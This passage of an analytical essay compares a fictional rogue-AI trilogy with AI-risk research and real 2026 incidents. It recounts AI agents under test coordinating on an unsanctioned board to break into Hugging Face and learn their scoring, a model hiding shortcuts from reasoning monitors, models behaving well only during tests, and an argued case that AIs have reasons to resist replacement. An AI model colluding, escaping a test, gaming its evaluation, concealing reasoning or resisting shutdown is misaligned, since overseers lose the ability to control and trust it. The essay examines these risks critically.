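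A real takeover might also involve many AI systems without a common mind. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated and found that about 1,200 agents in separate closed-off environments had used an unsanctioned message board (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, and they seem to have wanted to learn how their test was scored.

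KAMI's central control over the Moja makes it look vulnerable to a single blow, whereas a group of agents that coordinate by messages can lose many members and carry on. The company that owns the agents' computers can still switch the computers off, however. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by 80,000 Hours, treats the year's incidents as evidence that a global catastrophe could follow within one to ten years, though it acknowledges that they did no significant damage. 80,000 Hours has ranked loss of control to AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. The incidents are better evidence that AI agents will work together against their makers' wishes than that the agents could win.

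*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to run them. If AI takes over more of the work and the decisions, people can slowly lose their influence over these systems, even though each step can seem sensible. By the time they object, they may no longer be able to change anything.

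A Moja, by contrast, loses everything in one infection. Graßhoff's World Council is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. It owns every company and pays everyone a basic income, so people presumably depend on the state far more than it depends on them. That would be a reason to worry about the Council even without KAMI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. A society in serious trouble might not be able to keep building data centres. KAMI avoids this problem because its hardware spreads from body to body and keeps improving behind walls, where nobody supplies it with chips. Real AI still depends on factories, power stations and repair crews, so its makers have a means of controlling it that the World Council never had with KAMI.

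### Walls that make KAMI stronger

The exclusion zones have no exact counterpart in AI research, but a safety measure can teach an AI system to get around it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working out an answer. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

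Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up a shortcut, or by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of its notes. The penalty depended only on the notes, so either behavior would avoid it. Anyone who read only the notes would have thought the problem was shrinking.

If the World Council honestly believed in the zones, it made a similar mistake. It could see that the Moja stayed behind the walls and, in northern China, kept quiet, but it could not see, or did not look at, what the virus was becoming inside. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that parallels this quiet even more closely. It found that models may hide their real goals and behave well only during tests.

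KAMI and Google's model learn in different ways, however. KAMI appears to experiment on its captives deliberately, and it becomes a more dangerous opponent. The Google result doesn't require the model to have had a plan, because training changed the model much as breeding changes a dog. The penalty made the model less open, which doesn't mean it became more capable. Google could also measure the unmentioned shortcuts, and its policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, whereas the World Council has no remedy as easy as that.

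### What Andra could offer KAMI

Andra wants to talk to KAMI because she thinks it has a personality. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, also recommend dealing with AI instead of relying on force, but for reasons unrelated to personality. They consider AIs, conscious or not, that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and have at least moderate power.

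Under current law an AI is its company's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down, which in turn gives the AI more reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. Trade could change these incentives.

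| What the two sides do | Payoff without trade | Payoff with trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep the peace | 3 each | 6 each |
| One attacks a peaceful opponent | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, attacking a peaceful opponent brings a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and fighting back brings 1 instead of 0, so both sides attack and end up with 1 each. With trade, peace brings each side 6, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. It still makes sense to fight an attacker, so each side also needs a reason to expect peace from the other.

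Salib and Goldstein would create this trade by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, as corporations can. They don't think a single peace treaty would work, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. Instead they imagine billions of ordinary deals, such as an AI providing a cancer drug in return for computing power to use for its own goals. They are sceptical of just granting AIs a right not to be shut down, since people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew stronger. Threats alone would not help either, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has little to lose.

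The war of 2101 looks much like the situation without trade. The army kills the infected, KAMI takes more people, and neither side has reason to trust the other. Andra's doubts about destroying KAMI depend heavily on whether it has a personality, but a bargain would not. To make one, she would need to know what KAMI wants that people could safely give.

The comparison is weaker here because KAMI wants people, and every infection brings it closer to its goal. Its payoff for a successful attack might therefore be 10 instead of 4, and no ordinary trade would compensate it for giving that up. One can imagine a grim bargain in which KAMI takes willing members of the sects and leaves everyone else alone, but their consent might not mean much if they believe they are giving themselves to a god.

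KAMI is also very powerful by the third book. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell to an AI that was better than them at everything, since it might spend its time on more valuable work and leave the rest to them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find humans poor trading partners. Their objection is strong in KAMI's case, because an AI may gain more from trading with people than from ignoring them, but might gain even more by taking what they have. Andra's attempt would have been more likely to succeed decades earlier, when KAMI had fewer bodies and people had more to offer.

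### The sceptics' case

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they doubt that capability will turn into uncontrolled power, because organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved itself on less important ones. If a robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal when told to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

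"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could still show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. The paper treats deception by AI as an engineering problem and notes that advances in AI also help people detect it. Its main defences lie outside the AI itself, for example in better cybersecurity and in giving each system access only to what it needs.

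KAMI is an awkward case for this argument because it failed its first test. The soldiers' loss of compassion should have led to shutdown and redesign, but the birds got in before that could happen. Testing protects people only if the system being tested stays contained. The Hugging Face break-in raises the same problem in real life, since the agents were taking a test at the time. However, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, and KAMI began as a military project.

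They warn that defending humanity against a superintelligence means uniting against a common enemy and concentrating power, which makes that power easier to abuse. This warning fits the trilogy better than anything in the takeover literature. Graßhoff's World Council is such a government. It holds together because of KAMI, and under its rule soldiers secretly kill people who are still human.

Their critics mostly dispute the inference that slow change will be safe. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes their claim that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs. It also argues that gradual effects don't show that AI must resemble earlier technologies, though it allows that their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

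The sceptics have since allowed one large exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework as correct unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the pattern. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced an organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. KAMI would fall under the exception because it redesigns its own virus.

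### Takeover stories and public opinion

Another objection is that stories like Graßhoff's distort the debate. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that today's arguments about AI grew out of the science fiction of the 1990s, above all the novels and essays of Vernor Vinge. Vinge imagined a sudden "Singularity" after which machines might wipe out humanity or make people almost godlike. Farrell and Shalizi call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the debate. But an idea from a novel can still be right, and their essay is about intellectual history and does not measure how fiction affects readers.

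A 2019 survey by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal gives some idea of what the British public believed about AI when Graßhoff's first book appeared. The researchers asked a representative sample about eight common stories of what AI might bring, four hopeful and four frightening. Respondents were more excited than concerned about only two, an easier life and a longer one. A quarter thought that AI meant robots. The survey cannot show that fiction caused these views, since people may also have had good reasons to worry about their jobs.

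The trilogy could easily reinforce the confusion with robots, because KAMI's power is visible in the bodies it controls, even in the colour of their eyes. The OpenAI agents had no bodies and left their traces in messages and computer records. However, the trilogy gives a more accurate picture of motive than *Terminator* does, because KAMI does harm while trying to improve people.
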